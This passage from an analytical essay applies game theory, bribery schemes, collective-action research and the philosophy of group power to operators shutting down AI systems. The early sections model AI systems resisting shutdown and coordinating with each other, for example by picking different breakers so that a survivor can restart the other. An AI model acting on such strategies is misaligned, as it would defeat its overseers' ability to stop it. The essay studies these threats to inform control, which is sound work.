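Basilico and colleagues show this with two team members and an opponent, each with two actions. In the breaker example, two operators face a system with one hidden live breaker. If all three choose by tossing a fair coin, the operators succeed one time in four. But there is also an equilibrium in which both operators always pull B, the system always leaves A live, and the operators never stop it. An operator who alone switched to A would still fail because the other would still pull B, and the system can't do better by changing.

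The team gets 0 in this equilibrium and 0.25 in the best one, so no finite ratio limits the loss. Better information about the breakers would not help, because even if each operator knew exactly what the system and the other operator were doing, neither would have a reason to change alone.

Even a team that meets may have trouble finding the best strategies for its members to play separately. Suppose that stopping the system is worth 1 to two operators if they do it through A and 2 if they do it through B. In a game with these payoffs, Basilico and colleagues calculate that each operator should choose A with probability 2 − √2, or about 59%, which gives the team an expected payoff of about 0.34. A shared random draw would only need to pick A two times in three, and would give about 0.67.

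Finding team-maxmin strategies is in general *FNP-hard*, which means roughly that it is at least as hard as finding a solution to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Computer scientists do not expect a fast general method. Approximating the value is also hard, even with two team members and payoffs of only 0 and 1. The best correlated strategy is easier to compute because the team then acts as a single player, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team. If 31 operators each choose between two breakers, they have more than two billion joint actions.

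When Basilico and colleagues gave optimisation software an hour per game, it usually solved small games, those with two team members and up to 15 actions each.

Finding some approximate equilibrium is also much easier than finding the best one. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives a method whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the game and the precision required. But the equilibrium it finds may be bad for the team, like the one in which both operators always pull the disconnected breaker.

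### Several AI systems as a second team

So far we have assumed that the opponent is a single system, which has no trouble coordinating with itself. If the operators face several AI systems, those systems may have the same trouble coordinating with each other as the operators do.

When two individuals play a game in which one gains what the other loses, it makes no difference which of them has to reveal the probabilities of their moves first. This is John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Schulman and Vazirani show that the order can matter for two teams whose members randomize independently, and they measure the advantage of revealing last.

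In one of their games, adapted here, three operators and three AI systems each choose 0 or 1. If only one side is unanimous, that side wins, and if neither is, the game is a draw. If both are unanimous, the operators win when the two sides chose the same number and the systems win when they chose different ones.

If the operators commit first, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin. The systems know this and all choose 0. They lose only if all three operators also choose 0, so they win seven times in eight. If the systems commit first, the operators win seven times in eight for the same reason.

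Schulman and Vazirani score a guaranteed win as 1 and a guaranteed loss as −1. On that scale, the systems' expected score is 3/4 if they commit last and −3/4 if they commit first. The difference, here 3/2, is the *duality gap*. Schulman and Vazirani prove that the largest possible gap for teams of *k* members with two actions each is 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ). The largest possible gap approaches 2, the full width of the scale, as the teams grow, including when members have more than two actions.

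The gap is the sum of what each side loses by not having a shared random draw that its opponents cannot see. An earlier version, Schulman and Vazirani (2017), also considers a side whose members act separately against one whose members share a draw. If the separate side has k members with two actions each, it can lose up to 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ, or 3/4 for three members. The table gives the operators' chance of winning this game in each case.

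| Who has a hidden shared draw | Operators commit first | AI systems commit first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Only the AI systems | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Only the operators | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Both sides | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A shared draw helps only the side that has to commit first, which in practice is likely to be the side whose habits the other has had time to study. In this game, whether the AI systems can share a draw therefore matters a great deal if the operators know the systems' habits, but hardly at all if the systems have watched the operators for years.

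The operators are at a disadvantage even if only two of them commit before any of the AI systems do. Either the chance that both choose 0 or the chance that both choose 1 is at most 1/4, so the systems can all choose the number the two are less likely to share. Schulman and Vazirani use this argument to show that the systems then win at least three times in four, however many members the two teams have.

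However, the figure of 7/8 for separate AI systems assumes that they agree on a reply. When the operators toss fair coins, "all choose 0" and "all choose 1" are equally good replies, so the systems have to pick the same one, which is the same coordination problem the operators had. If the systems also tossed coins, they would be unanimous only one time in four. They might avoid the problem with a common rule, such as choosing 0 when in doubt, but they would need to share that rule beforehand.

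Training agents separately may not give them such a rule or a shared random draw. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that standard methods, which train each agent to act on its own policy, cannot reach the coordinated result even in the two-member hidden-breaker game. Their method gives the agents a common random signal before play, and the agents learn what to do for each signal.

In some games, opponents gain nothing from a shared draw. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) studies a team facing several independent opponents, such as rangers facing several poachers. Each opponent's payoff depends on the team's actions and its own, but not on the other opponents' actions. Maddila and colleagues prove that the opponents' total payoff depends only on how often each takes each action, so they do just as well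 by drawing separately.

Whether this applies to AI systems depends on how their successes combine. Suppose the operators share a draw and all pull the same breaker, while each of two AI systems secretly chooses which breaker would stop it. If the damage is proportional to the number of systems left running, the systems' choices make no difference, because on average one survives whatever they choose. But suppose a surviving system can restart the other. If the systems toss separate coins, the operators stop both one time in four. If the systems agree to choose different breakers, they can force the survival of one, which neither can do alone. Which case is the better model also depends on whether real AI systems coordinate, an empirical question.

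### Worst cases and typical games

The limits on the price of uncorrelation and the duality gap describe the worst case for games of each size. Schulman and Vazirani call their examples with large gaps "highly structured" and leave open which natural conditions would keep the gap small.

Basilico and colleagues tested the price of uncorrelation on games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, using a hundred games of each size and teams of two to four members. The average ratio was close to 1 throughout. For two members, it settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, far below the worst-case limit, which is 100 when each has 100 actions.

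This is less reassuring than it sounds. If payoffs are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, a team with many actions that chooses among them at random will average about a half whatever its opponent does. No plan can do much more than twice as well, because the highest possible payoff is 1. In a task that fails unless everybody does the same thing, such a team would usually fail, so coordination could help much more. The ratio also stayed low in most of the more structured games tested, but not in one based on firms that compete by setting prices, where a shared draw seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

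How much harm the opponent can do also affects the loss. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, study travellers who want to cross a road network as cheaply as possible while interceptors add costs to some of the roads. The interceptors can make a road more expensive but cannot close it. In their simplest example, *n* travellers, not counting the interceptor, choose among *m* separate roads of equal length, and the group pays for each road that at least one of them uses. With a shared draw they all take the same road. With separate draws, they cost the group more by a factor of

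*m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ)

which is the average number of different roads they use. For three travellers and two roads this is 1.75, compared with a ratio of 4 for the three operators. For 31 travellers it is just under 2, compared with about a billion for 31 operators. Across all networks of this kind, the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of travellers, not exponentially.

The result changes even more when a shutdown needs only some of the operators. Suppose 31 operators can each pull breaker A or B, only one of which is live, and they don't know which. The system stops if at least ten of them pull the live one. They can guarantee a stop by agreeing that 15 will pull A and 16 will pull B, even if the system knows the plan. If each operator tosses a coin without agreeing on a plan, at least ten pull the live breaker 98.5% of the time. If they all followed one coin toss, they would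 succeed only half the time.

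## When members need agreement and binding commitment

The generals, the robbers and the three operators mostly wanted their group to succeed, but they failed because they couldn't tell what to do. A group can also fail when its members know exactly what to do. The three operators had all heard and accepted a plan, but it collapsed when somebody bribed the third, who then gained by breaking it.

### Two prisoners

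The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Turrini (2011), in *Strategic Reasoning in Interdependence*, retells it with two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, held by a prosecutor in separate cells. Each can confess or stay silent. The table gives illustrative prison terms for the prosecutor's offer.

| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 1 year each | Tanya 10 years, Cinque none |
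| Tanya confesses | Tanya none, Cinque 10 years | 5 years each |

Whatever Cinque does, Tanya serves less time if she confesses, and the same is true of Cinque. If both care only about their own sentences, they both confess and serve five years, although they could have served one.

In coalition logic, the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma can force the outcome in which both stay silent, and both know this. They don't have a coordination problem, because confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does.

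Turrini then lets Tanya slip out of her cell at night and talk to Cinque. If they can make a binding agreement, they can decide as a coalition and both stay silent. If they can only exchange promises, Tanya still has the same reason to confess, because confessing is better for her whether or not Cinque keeps his word.

### Plans that members would keep to

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a stricter condition, *strong equilibrium*, in which no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same.

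The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. If both prisoners confess, they would both gain by switching to silence together, and a prisoner who stays silent would always gain by confessing.

One may object that the switch to silence shouldn't count, because it wouldn't last. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston addressed this in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria* (1987). In a *coalition-proof equilibrium*, no coalition can gain by a change of plan that would last. A change lasts if no smaller group within the coalition would gain by a further change that would also last. Two confessions are coalition-proof because prisoners who switched to silence would each switch back.

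The prisoners therefore need something to hold them to their agreement. Members who agree on a strong equilibrium don't, because no member or faction can gain by breaking away.

### A hundred people and a project

Suppose a project employs 100 people and halts if at least 60 of them refuse to work on it. Halting it raises the payoff of all 100 by 10, including those who kept working, and refusing lowers a person's own payoff by 1. The table gives one person's payoff.

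| Number of others who refuse | She refuses | She works |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly 59 | 9 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 9 | 10 |

If nobody randomizes, there are two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, nobody refuses, because refusing alone would cost 1 and achieve nothing. In the other, exactly 60 people refuse. Each of them would lose 9 by going back to work, because the project would then continue, and each of the other 40 would lose 1 by joining the refusal. With any other number, somebody who refused would do better by working.

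Everyone working is not a strong equilibrium, because any 60 people could refuse together and gain 9 each. Sixty people refusing while 40 work is a strong equilibrium. The 40 already have the highest possible payoff, so only the refusers could want a change, and if any of them went back to work, the project would continue.

Once a particular 60 have agreed to refuse, and each trusts the others to understand the situation, nobody needs to enforce the agreement. Deciding who the 60 will be is harder, because there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose them and everyone would rather be among the 40 who don't have to refuse. If the 100 people cared only about halting the project, they could all refuse, since extra refusals would do no harm.

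The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue an interest all their members share. Each member enjoys the result whether or not she helped achieve it, and her help rarely makes a difference.

The example supports his claim if nobody has chosen which 60 people will refuse. Suppose each of the 100 refuses with the same probability. One person's refusal matters only if exactly 59 others refuse, and the chance of that is at most about 8%, whatever the probability of refusal. The expected benefit of refusing is therefore at most about 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1, so nobody refuses. With 10,000 people and a threshold of 6,000, the chance would be at most about 0.8%, and halting the project would have to be worth more than 120 to each person before anyone had reason to refuse.

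Olson thought large groups overcome this mainly through coercion or *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on what a member does. If colleagues shun anyone who works on the project, and this makes working on it worse for them by 2, refusing becomes better in every row of the table. But shunning a colleague may be unpleasant, and each person may prefer to leave it to the others.

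His argument is weaker when the group can name the 60 in advance, because each of them then knows that the project will continue unless she refuses.

### A promise that costs nothing

Now suppose a sponsor who wants the project to continue promises to pay 10 to anyone who works when exactly 59 others have refused. This changes one number in the table. In the middle row, working now brings 10 instead of 0, while refusing still brings 9.

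Working is now better by 1 in every row, so all 100 people work. Because nobody refuses, the sponsor owes nothing. Everyone ends up with 0, although each would have received 9 or 10 if 60 had refused.

The promise changes what people want to do, but any 60 of them still have the coalitional ability to halt the project, because 60 refusals would halt it just as before. The project continues even though, by regularity, the sponsor and the other 40 together cannot force it to.

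The promise also removes every strong equilibrium. Sixty people could still gain by refusing together, but each would then gain 1 more by going back to work. Everyone working is therefore coalition-proof but not strong, like both players confessing in the prisoner's dilemma.

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó devised the original scheme. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) introduces it with an example in which three neighbours own a green area that a developer wants to buy cheaply and cover with houses. The sale needs two of their three votes and would hurt all of them. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a "yes" vote, and full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. A neighbour whose vote is decisive therefore loses nothing by the sale, and one whose vote isn't decisive can't change the outcome and may as well take the penny. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive,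 and the developer gets the sale approved at the low price for three pennies in bribes. The sponsor doesn't need to pay these bribes, because people already save 1 by working.

Dal Bó proves that the scheme works for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. He describes the result as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Talking doesn't help the voters, because voting yes is best for each of them whatever the others intend. A single decision-maker with the same preferences would have demanded compensation, so a committee can be cheaper to corrupt than an individual.

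The scheme requires more of the sponsor than of the people who receive the promise. They don't have to sign anything or know what the others have been offered, but they must believe that the sponsor would pay. If exactly 59 people refused, the sponsor would owe 10 to each of the other 41, or 410 in all. Dal Bó assumes that the sponsor can commit to paying this, and suggests that a large company might keep its promises to one legislature after another to protect its reputation.

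The sponsor also has to observe who worked and how many refused. In the published version of the article, Dal Bó (2007) says a key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently. A sponsor who can see only whether the project continues would have to promise 41 people slightly more than 9 each if it does, and would actually have to pay them just over 369 in total. The same is true of a sponsor who can see whether each person worked but cannot make payment depend on what the others did. Dal Bó notes that with secret ballots and published totals, an outsider could still design schemes that cost almost nothing, but they are complicated and would probably have to be advertised in the mass media.

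Several things make the scheme expensive or defeat it:

- *Unanimity.* If a single refusal could halt the project, everyone who worked would be decisive. The sponsor would have to pay all 100 people, at a cost of just over 900.
- *A personal cost of working.* Suppose colleagues shun anyone who works, at a cost of 2 to that person. The sponsor now has to pay for work that isn't decisive. The cheapest way is to pay 42 people slightly more than 1 each, or just over 42 in all. Dal Bó's equivalent is a legislator who loses votes at home by supporting a bad project.
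- *Contracts among the members.* If they can sign before the sponsor makes any offers, they can agree that those who work will compensate those who refuse. This can raise the sponsor's costs as far as they like, provided that they have enough money and somebody enforces the contract. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose.
- *A right to change the rule.* A committee that can first vote in secret to require unanimity can no longer be captured for nothing. If any one member can impose unanimity, outsiders can never push through a project that does more harm than good, but every member then has a veto over everything.

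### A ruler who divides the citizens

A ruler can also pay some citizens to tolerate the mistreatment of others. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending citizens' rights as a coordination problem that citizens struggle to solve without a central organiser because their positions differ. He argues that a democracy is stable only if officials have an interest in respecting its limits.

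*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) gives numerical payoffs for Weingast's game. A ruler faces two citizens and can take 6 from one or both. Half of what is taken is destroyed, so the ruler gains 3 from each citizen robbed. The attempt fails only if both citizens challenge it, and a citizen who challenges bears a cost whether or not the challenge succeeds. If the ruler robs both citizens, they have a common interest in resisting, although each will hold back if she expects the other to. But the ruler can instead rob one citizen and give the other 1 of the 3 gained.

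The second citizen is now better off than if the ruler had robbed nobody. If she is selfish, she won't challenge him, so the victim has no reason to challenge him either. Together they could force the ruler to fail, and the victim would welcome that, but the second citizen has been paid not to join. Unlike Dal Bó's developer, this ruler does pay, but with the victim's money.

Weingast shows that if the game goes on indefinitely, the citizens can deter the ruler by each making their support conditional on the other's. A citizen who fails to help once can expect no help in future, and the ruler will then rob both. With the payoffs above, this works if citizens value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. However, Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can make threats too. If the favoured citizen resists, the ruler can rob her next time and favour the other citizen, who may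 not return her help.

Cason and Mui looked at experimental games of eight rounds in which the leader mostly continued to rob somebody. In nine of these games, only the favoured player resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine the leader then turned on that player. Even when the game was repeated, leaders used divide-and-conquer at least half the time. When the experimenters reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted more often.

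Messages helped more than repetition did. Each subordinate could send the other a non-binding signal, hidden from the leader, of whether they intended to resist. Joint resistance became substantially more common, and the favoured subordinate's signal mattered most. This shouldn't happen if everyone is selfish, because the favoured subordinate then gains by giving in whatever the messages are. Cason and Mui's explanation is that some people will accept a loss to stop a leader from robbing somebody else, and that messages help them find each other.

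*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), a later experiment, found that joint resistance succeeded 58% of the time when people could write freely, compared with 15% when communication was more restricted. Cason and Mui also replaced each individual with a group that made its decisions together, and the rates of resistance and divide-and-conquer didn't change. These games have only three parties and small stakes, but they are evidence that talk can help even where selfish players would ignore it.

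### Contracts, rules and public signals

Groups often find ways around these problems. In an *assurance contract*, each signatory promises to contribute only if enough others sign. The 100 people could sign a contract to refuse that takes effect only if at least 60 sign, so nobody risks refusing in vain. An AI company's promise to slow down if its rivals do the same would have this form. But people may still leave the signing to others, because someone who expects 60 other signatures gets 10 by staying out and 9 by signing.

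In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variation that uses the sponsor's trick in the group's favour. The organiser also promises to pay each signer a small amount, say 1, if the contract fails. If fewer than 60 people have signed, anyone who hasn't would now gain by signing. So in every equilibrium where nobody randomizes, exactly 60 people sign and the organiser never has to pay.

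An assurance contract also defeats the sponsor's original promise. If only 59 people sign, the contract has no effect and nobody refuses, so a person who stays out collects nothing. The sponsor could respond by promising a penny to anyone who doesn't sign, plus 10 if exactly 59 others sign, and nobody would then sign the ordinary contract. A trusted organiser could prevent this by keeping the signatures secret until there are 60, since the sponsor couldn't tell 59 signatures from none. This all assumes that someone will enforce the contract once it takes effect.

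A clear public rule may be enough when people would resist if they expected others to. A government that wants to violate people's rights usually needs many administrators to carry out its orders. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) argues that human rights laws can coordinate these administrators' expectations if the laws are common knowledge. An administrator who receives an illegal order then has some reason to think that colleagues will also recognise it as illegal and refuse. Campaigns to publicise such laws can therefore affect whether a government obeys them, even if no court enforces them.

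Hadfield and Weingast make a similar argument about ordinary citizens, who can punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them. Citizens need a shared standard for what deserves punishment, which an institution can provide by stating it clearly, openly and consistently. According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, economists broadly agree that a constitution can sustain itself only if it sets clear public limits on rulers and benefits both rulers and citizens. A public rule helps people agree on when to resist, but it doesn't remove the temptation that the sponsor's promise creates.

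The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected much of the evidence that groups can enforce their own agreements. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that share fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water, where each user gains by taking more than a fair share. In one of her cases, about a hundred local fishers at Alanya, Turkey, had been fighting over the best fishing spots. After years of trial and error, they listed the spots and began drawing lots for them each September. Each boat started at the spot it had drawn and moved to the next one every day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot had a strong reason to be there and would notice anyone who had taken it.

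The lottery decides who goes where, so nobody has to win an argument about it. The 100 people could likewise draw lots to decide who will refuse. The daily rotation also makes enforcement easy, because the person a cheater would harm is already there.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested similar situations in the laboratory. Groups did much better when they could talk face to face, even though nothing bound them to their promises. Those that also chose their own system of penalties did better still and broke few of their agreements.

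This is strong evidence against the view that a group needs an outside authority to make its members keep their agreements. But the most successful communities in Ostrom's book had fairly stable memberships, and their members could watch one another and expected to deal with one another for years. She also describes other Turkish fisheries that had more boats and rival groups of users, where the fishers never arrived at workable rules. The fishers of Alanya also had no wealthy opponent offering to pay them to break their rules.

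### Logics that take account of interests

Some logicians have tried to include members' interests in the definition of joint ability. Turrini objects that the usual definition treats every combination of members' actions as within a coalition's ability, including ones that no sensible member would agree to. For example, Tanya and Cinque can together ensure that she stays silent while he confesses. But Tanya would do better by confessing, and she would also want Cinque to stay silent, so it is hard to see why she would agree to this.

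In Turrini's view, coalitions form only when members can each do something for the others. The prisoners Tanya and Cinque have something to trade because each benefits from the other's silence. Turrini's thesis builds a theory of agreements on this mutual dependence, together with a logic for reasoning about them. The theory helps separate deals that people might make from those they never would. Staying silent is a deal the prisoners might make, but they would still need a way to make it binding.

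Goranko and Enqvist (2018), in *Socially Friendly and Group Protecting Coalition Logics*, ask whether members can cooperate without exposing themselves to a loss. In their example, Alice and Bob each have a password-protected server and want to exchange passwords, but neither wants to give one away and get nothing in return. The pair can force a successful exchange by sending their passwords at the same moment, so the corresponding formula of coalition logic is true. But neither is safe, because the other might send a false password.

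Their *group-protecting coalition logic* has a stronger formula. Let *a* mean that Alice can read Bob's data and *b* that Bob can read Alice's:

⟨[{Alice, Bob} ▷ (a ∧ b), Alice ▷ (b → a), Bob ▷ (a → b)]⟩

The formula is true when a single joint action achieves the exchange and each player's part in it protects that player whatever the other does. Alice's part must guarantee that if Bob can read her data, she can read his. The formula is false for the simple exchange. Goranko and Enqvist argue that it becomes true if a second round lets each player either accept the result or change their password. This seems to require that a change by either player cancels the exchange for both. Otherwise, Bob could send the right password and then change it while Alice leaves hers alone.

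The same kind of formula distinguishes the 100 people with an assurance contract from the same people without one. Suppose 60 of them want to halt the project, and each wants a guarantee that she won't refuse in vain. Without a contract, the 60 can force a halt by refusing to work, but none of them has that guarantee, because the other 59 may work. With an enforceable contract, each can sign knowing that she will have to refuse only if at least 59 others must too. The group-protecting formula is therefore false without the contract and true with it, while the formula of coalition logic is true in both cases.

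But members can be protected against loss and still have no reason to take part. If the sponsor can see the signatures and pays people not to sign, the group-protecting formula remains true, because all 60 could still sign and each would be safe, even though none of them has any reason to.

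## Whether an unorganised group has power at all

Any 60 of the 100 people could halt the project by refusing to work on it, even if they have no leader, no standing agreement and no way of making decisions together. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position have power as a group. Moral philosophers came to the question by asking whether strangers are to blame for a harm they could have prevented together, and political philosophers by asking whether an unorganised public can restrain its rulers.

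### Two strangers and a beam

A beam has fallen on a man in the street. Nobody can lift it alone, but any two people can, and two strangers are standing beside it.

On the conditional view of power, associated with Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), a group has power over any outcome that would follow if its members wanted it and acted. The strangers would free the man if they both wanted to, so they have the power to free him even if neither cares about him. The view rightly distinguishes inability from unwillingness, because people who refuse to help can't excuse themselves by saying they were never going to.

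Suppose a wall separates the strangers, so that each can reach one end of the beam but doesn't know the other stranger is there. Both want to free the man, but each knows she can't lift the beam alone, so she runs for help, and he dies. Whether the pair had power over this outcome depends on what "act" means. If it means that each does what seems best to her, given what she wants, they had no power to save him. If it means that each does her part of a successful lift, they had the power, but only because the condition now includes the coordination they lacked. On this more lenient reading, the conditional view comes close to coalitional ability.

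*Power and luck* (2012) reports a related definition by the political scientist Keith Dowding, in which an actor's power is the probability that she gets what she wants if she acts, taken across situations that differ only in what everyone else wants. A stranger beside a willing partner therefore has no more power over the beam than a stranger beside an unwilling one, though she is luckier. Applying the definition to the two strangers as a pair raises the question of whose wants to vary, because the partner is no longer part of "everyone else". A definition of their joint power has to specify what happens when both want the same thing.

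Virginia Held's article "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970) started much of the debate about such strangers. Held argued that they can be responsible as a group for failing to act together when any reasonable person could see what to do, which suggests that they could have done so. Where the right action is less obvious, she thought they might still be to blame for not organising themselves to choose one. In one of her examples, three passers-by argue about how to free a man from a collapsed building until he dies.

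Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports Stanley Bates's objection that the groups in Held's examples all discuss what to do and have at least an informal way of deciding. So they are not quite random, and we can learn little from them about strangers on opposite sides of a wall. In Petersson's own version of the beam case, any two people could lift the girder. If the victim would have lived had any pair lifted it, then every pair that didn't is causally involved in his death to the same degree. Most people would blame only those who knowingly left him there. Petersson therefore looks for something in the members' attitudes that makes them more than an arbitrary set of people. In his account of collective action, each member must think of the activity as something the group does, and this thought must help explain her behaviour.

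Others also require something weaker than organisation. Schmid (2017), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, holds that strangers can be collectively to blame for not acting jointly, depending on their practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. According to *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, people without a decision procedure can still deliberate as a group by team reasoning. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, lists Held and Holly Lawford-Smith among several philosophers who think that members of some unstructured groups can act jointly. Felix Pinkert, in *What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do* (2014), requires more than a suitable combination of actions but less than a standing organisation.

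However, blame is an imperfect guide to ability, because people can be blameless for not doing something they were able to do. The strangers behind the wall are blameless because they didn't know about each other, but they may still have been able to act. Comparing the possible tests of ability directly is a better way to find out what the pair could do.

| Two people near the beam | Would he go free if each did her part? | Would he go free if each wanted it? | Are they organised? |
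|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers in plain view of each other | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strangers with a wall between them | Yes | No | No |
| Members of one rescue crew | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring organisation is too strict, because strangers who can see each other can coordinate with a nod and a count of three. Asking only whether the man would go free if each did her part is too lenient, at least for anyone who wants to know whether to expect a rescue. The middle column seems to match what most people mean by "they could have saved him". It makes a group's power depend on what its members can see and expect, as well as on their strength.

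### A room that any one person can leave

Two of the strangers can lift the beam together, but none can lift it alone. G. A. Cohen's *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) describes the opposite case, in which each member of a group can do something that they cannot all do. Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Anyone who picks it up and opens the door may leave, but the door then locks permanently behind her. Nobody goes for the key. Each of the ten is therefore free to leave, since none of the others would stop her, even though only one of them can leave.

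Write Lᵢ for "person i leaves" and ◇ for "some combination of everyone's actions brings it about that". Then

∀i ◇Lᵢ is true, and ◇∀i Lᵢ is false

Cohen thought that workers under capitalism were in a similar position. Many individual workers could escape by opening a small shop, because there were more such openings than workers trying to take them, but there were far too few for everyone. Each was free to leave the working class only if most of the others didn't use the same freedom. Cohen concluded that workers could be individually free to leave but collectively unfree.

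The "can" in Cohen's room is weaker than coalitional ability. None of the ten can guarantee her own escape, because somebody else may reach the key first. But his point holds for the everyday sense of "can", and it rebuts a common argument. Showing that any employee could resign tomorrow and find another job doesn't show that all of them could, just as showing that no stranger can lift a beam alone doesn't show that two of them can't lift it together.

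### Simpson's argument that nobody is free

The political dispute concerns *republicanism*, a theory of freedom whose best-known modern defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans start from a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. They hold that he is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever she chose. Freedom therefore requires the absence of *domination*, an uncontrolled power to interfere in someone's choices. Interference that you control is harmless. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and ask her to return it only at a day's notice, she doesn't dominate you by making you wait.

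Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could be free in this sense. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is unfree if others have a power to interfere with her that nothing outside their own will controls. Their kindness or conscience is not enough, however reliable it may be.
2. The state protects people from one another, and to do so it needs the power to interfere with any of them.
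3. Only the people can control the state. They do it by being ready to resist, through votes, protests, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution.
4. The people have no settled way of forming a single will, so they hold this power only because enough of them could act together.
5. If the possibility of acting together gives the people power over the state, it also gives other sets of people power over anyone they could overpower together.
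6. Everyone lives among such people, including kings, presidents and generals. No institution can remove the danger, because only other people can protect her, and they could combine against her too.
7. All that finally holds these people back is their own will, which by step 1 doesn't make her free.

Denying that possible cooperation gives anyone power does not help either, because the people would then have no control over the state, and the state would dominate everyone.

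Simpson supports step 5 with two versions of a story about three masters, any two of whom could together overpower a slave. In one, the first master is ready to attack, but the other two are kind and refuse to help her. The slave is plainly at the mercy of those two, since either could decide to join the attack. In the other, all three are kind. Simpson says the slave is still unfree, because he would still be wise to seek their favour, and republicans regard the need to please the powerful as a mark of unfreedom.

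His real-life counterpart is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not two. If a furious Brahmin looks for an accomplice, the Dalit is safe only if every bystander refuses. Suppose instead that all the villagers have come to reject caste. He no longer worries about them, but only their beliefs have changed. Simpson argues that, on step 1's account of freedom, a change in their beliefs can't make him free.

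A republican might answer that domination is always a relation between two wills. Simpson takes a test for this from Niko Kolodny, who suggested it without endorsing it. Someone has power over you if she would succeed in interfering with you if she willed it and everyone else's will stayed the same. Each of the other two masters passes this test when one is already willing to interfere, but none of the three passes when all are kind.

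Simpson objects that this test misses powers that nobody doubts. Holidaymakers on a beach can save a swimmer by forming a chain, although none of them could reach him alone. Or suppose a nuclear launch needs a president, a minister and a general to turn their keys at the same time. If all three are unwilling, each fails the test, but together they surely have the power to launch. No ordinary citizen passes the test with respect to the state either, so a republican who relied on it would have to give up popular control.

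Under Simpson's replacement, the "Can Do Together" test, people who could coordinate have the power to interfere if they would succeed when they all willed to interfere "by coordinating". This is close to the lenient reading of the conditional view. The strangers with a wall between them pass if they count as people who could coordinate, but Simpson leaves that question to be settled before the test is applied. Much of the case against him consists of attempts to settle it.

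### Muggers who never meet

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept most of the argument but reject step 5. They distinguish three ways in which many people can do what one can't. Shoppers move prices without meaning to. A company acts through a lasting structure that makes its decisions. Between these are *teams*, such as people who join a boycott, who act together for a limited purpose without forming anything permanent. Lovett and Pettit agree with Simpson that the people who control a state are a team, but they deny that every potential team can act as a team.

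Lovett and Pettit's main example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the many people who live nearby could attack her successfully, but none could do it alone. Suppose two of them happen to want to attack her, and each would welcome a partner. Lovett and Pettit argue that these two still lack the ability. They would also need common awareness that they both want to do it and of a strategy, such as a place and time to meet. Neither can easily find out about the other, because in a decent society it is risky to ask a neighbour to join you in a mugging.

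Lovett and Pettit call people a *capable* team if they would meet these conditions as soon as they shared the wish. Such a team dominates its potential victims even if it never forms the wish. They describe a Black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white customers orders him out, the others will not object, and that they will join in if he refuses, so they have power over him as soon as he walks in. The customers of an ordinary café today could also throw a stranger out if they all tried, but they have no such understanding.

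The masters dominate the slave if and only if they have an understanding with one another, and Simpson's stories leave out whether they do. But three masters could reach an understanding in a short conversation, so the slave has every reason to fear them. Lovett and Pettit grant this. They reply that he fears the masters will become able to interfere, not that they already are, and that even teams "within such easy reach" of ability dominate nobody.

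This is hard to square with the rest of the theory. Republicans hold that the slave of a kind master is unfree even if she will almost certainly stay kind, so it would be strange for them to say that a slave with three kind masters is free of domination until the masters have talked to each other. Lovett and Pettit also weaken their own condition by allowing that a capable team need not have a strategy for the attack, so long as it has a strategy for getting together to plan it. Three masters who eat together may well have such a strategy.

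### The same two strangers with different expectations

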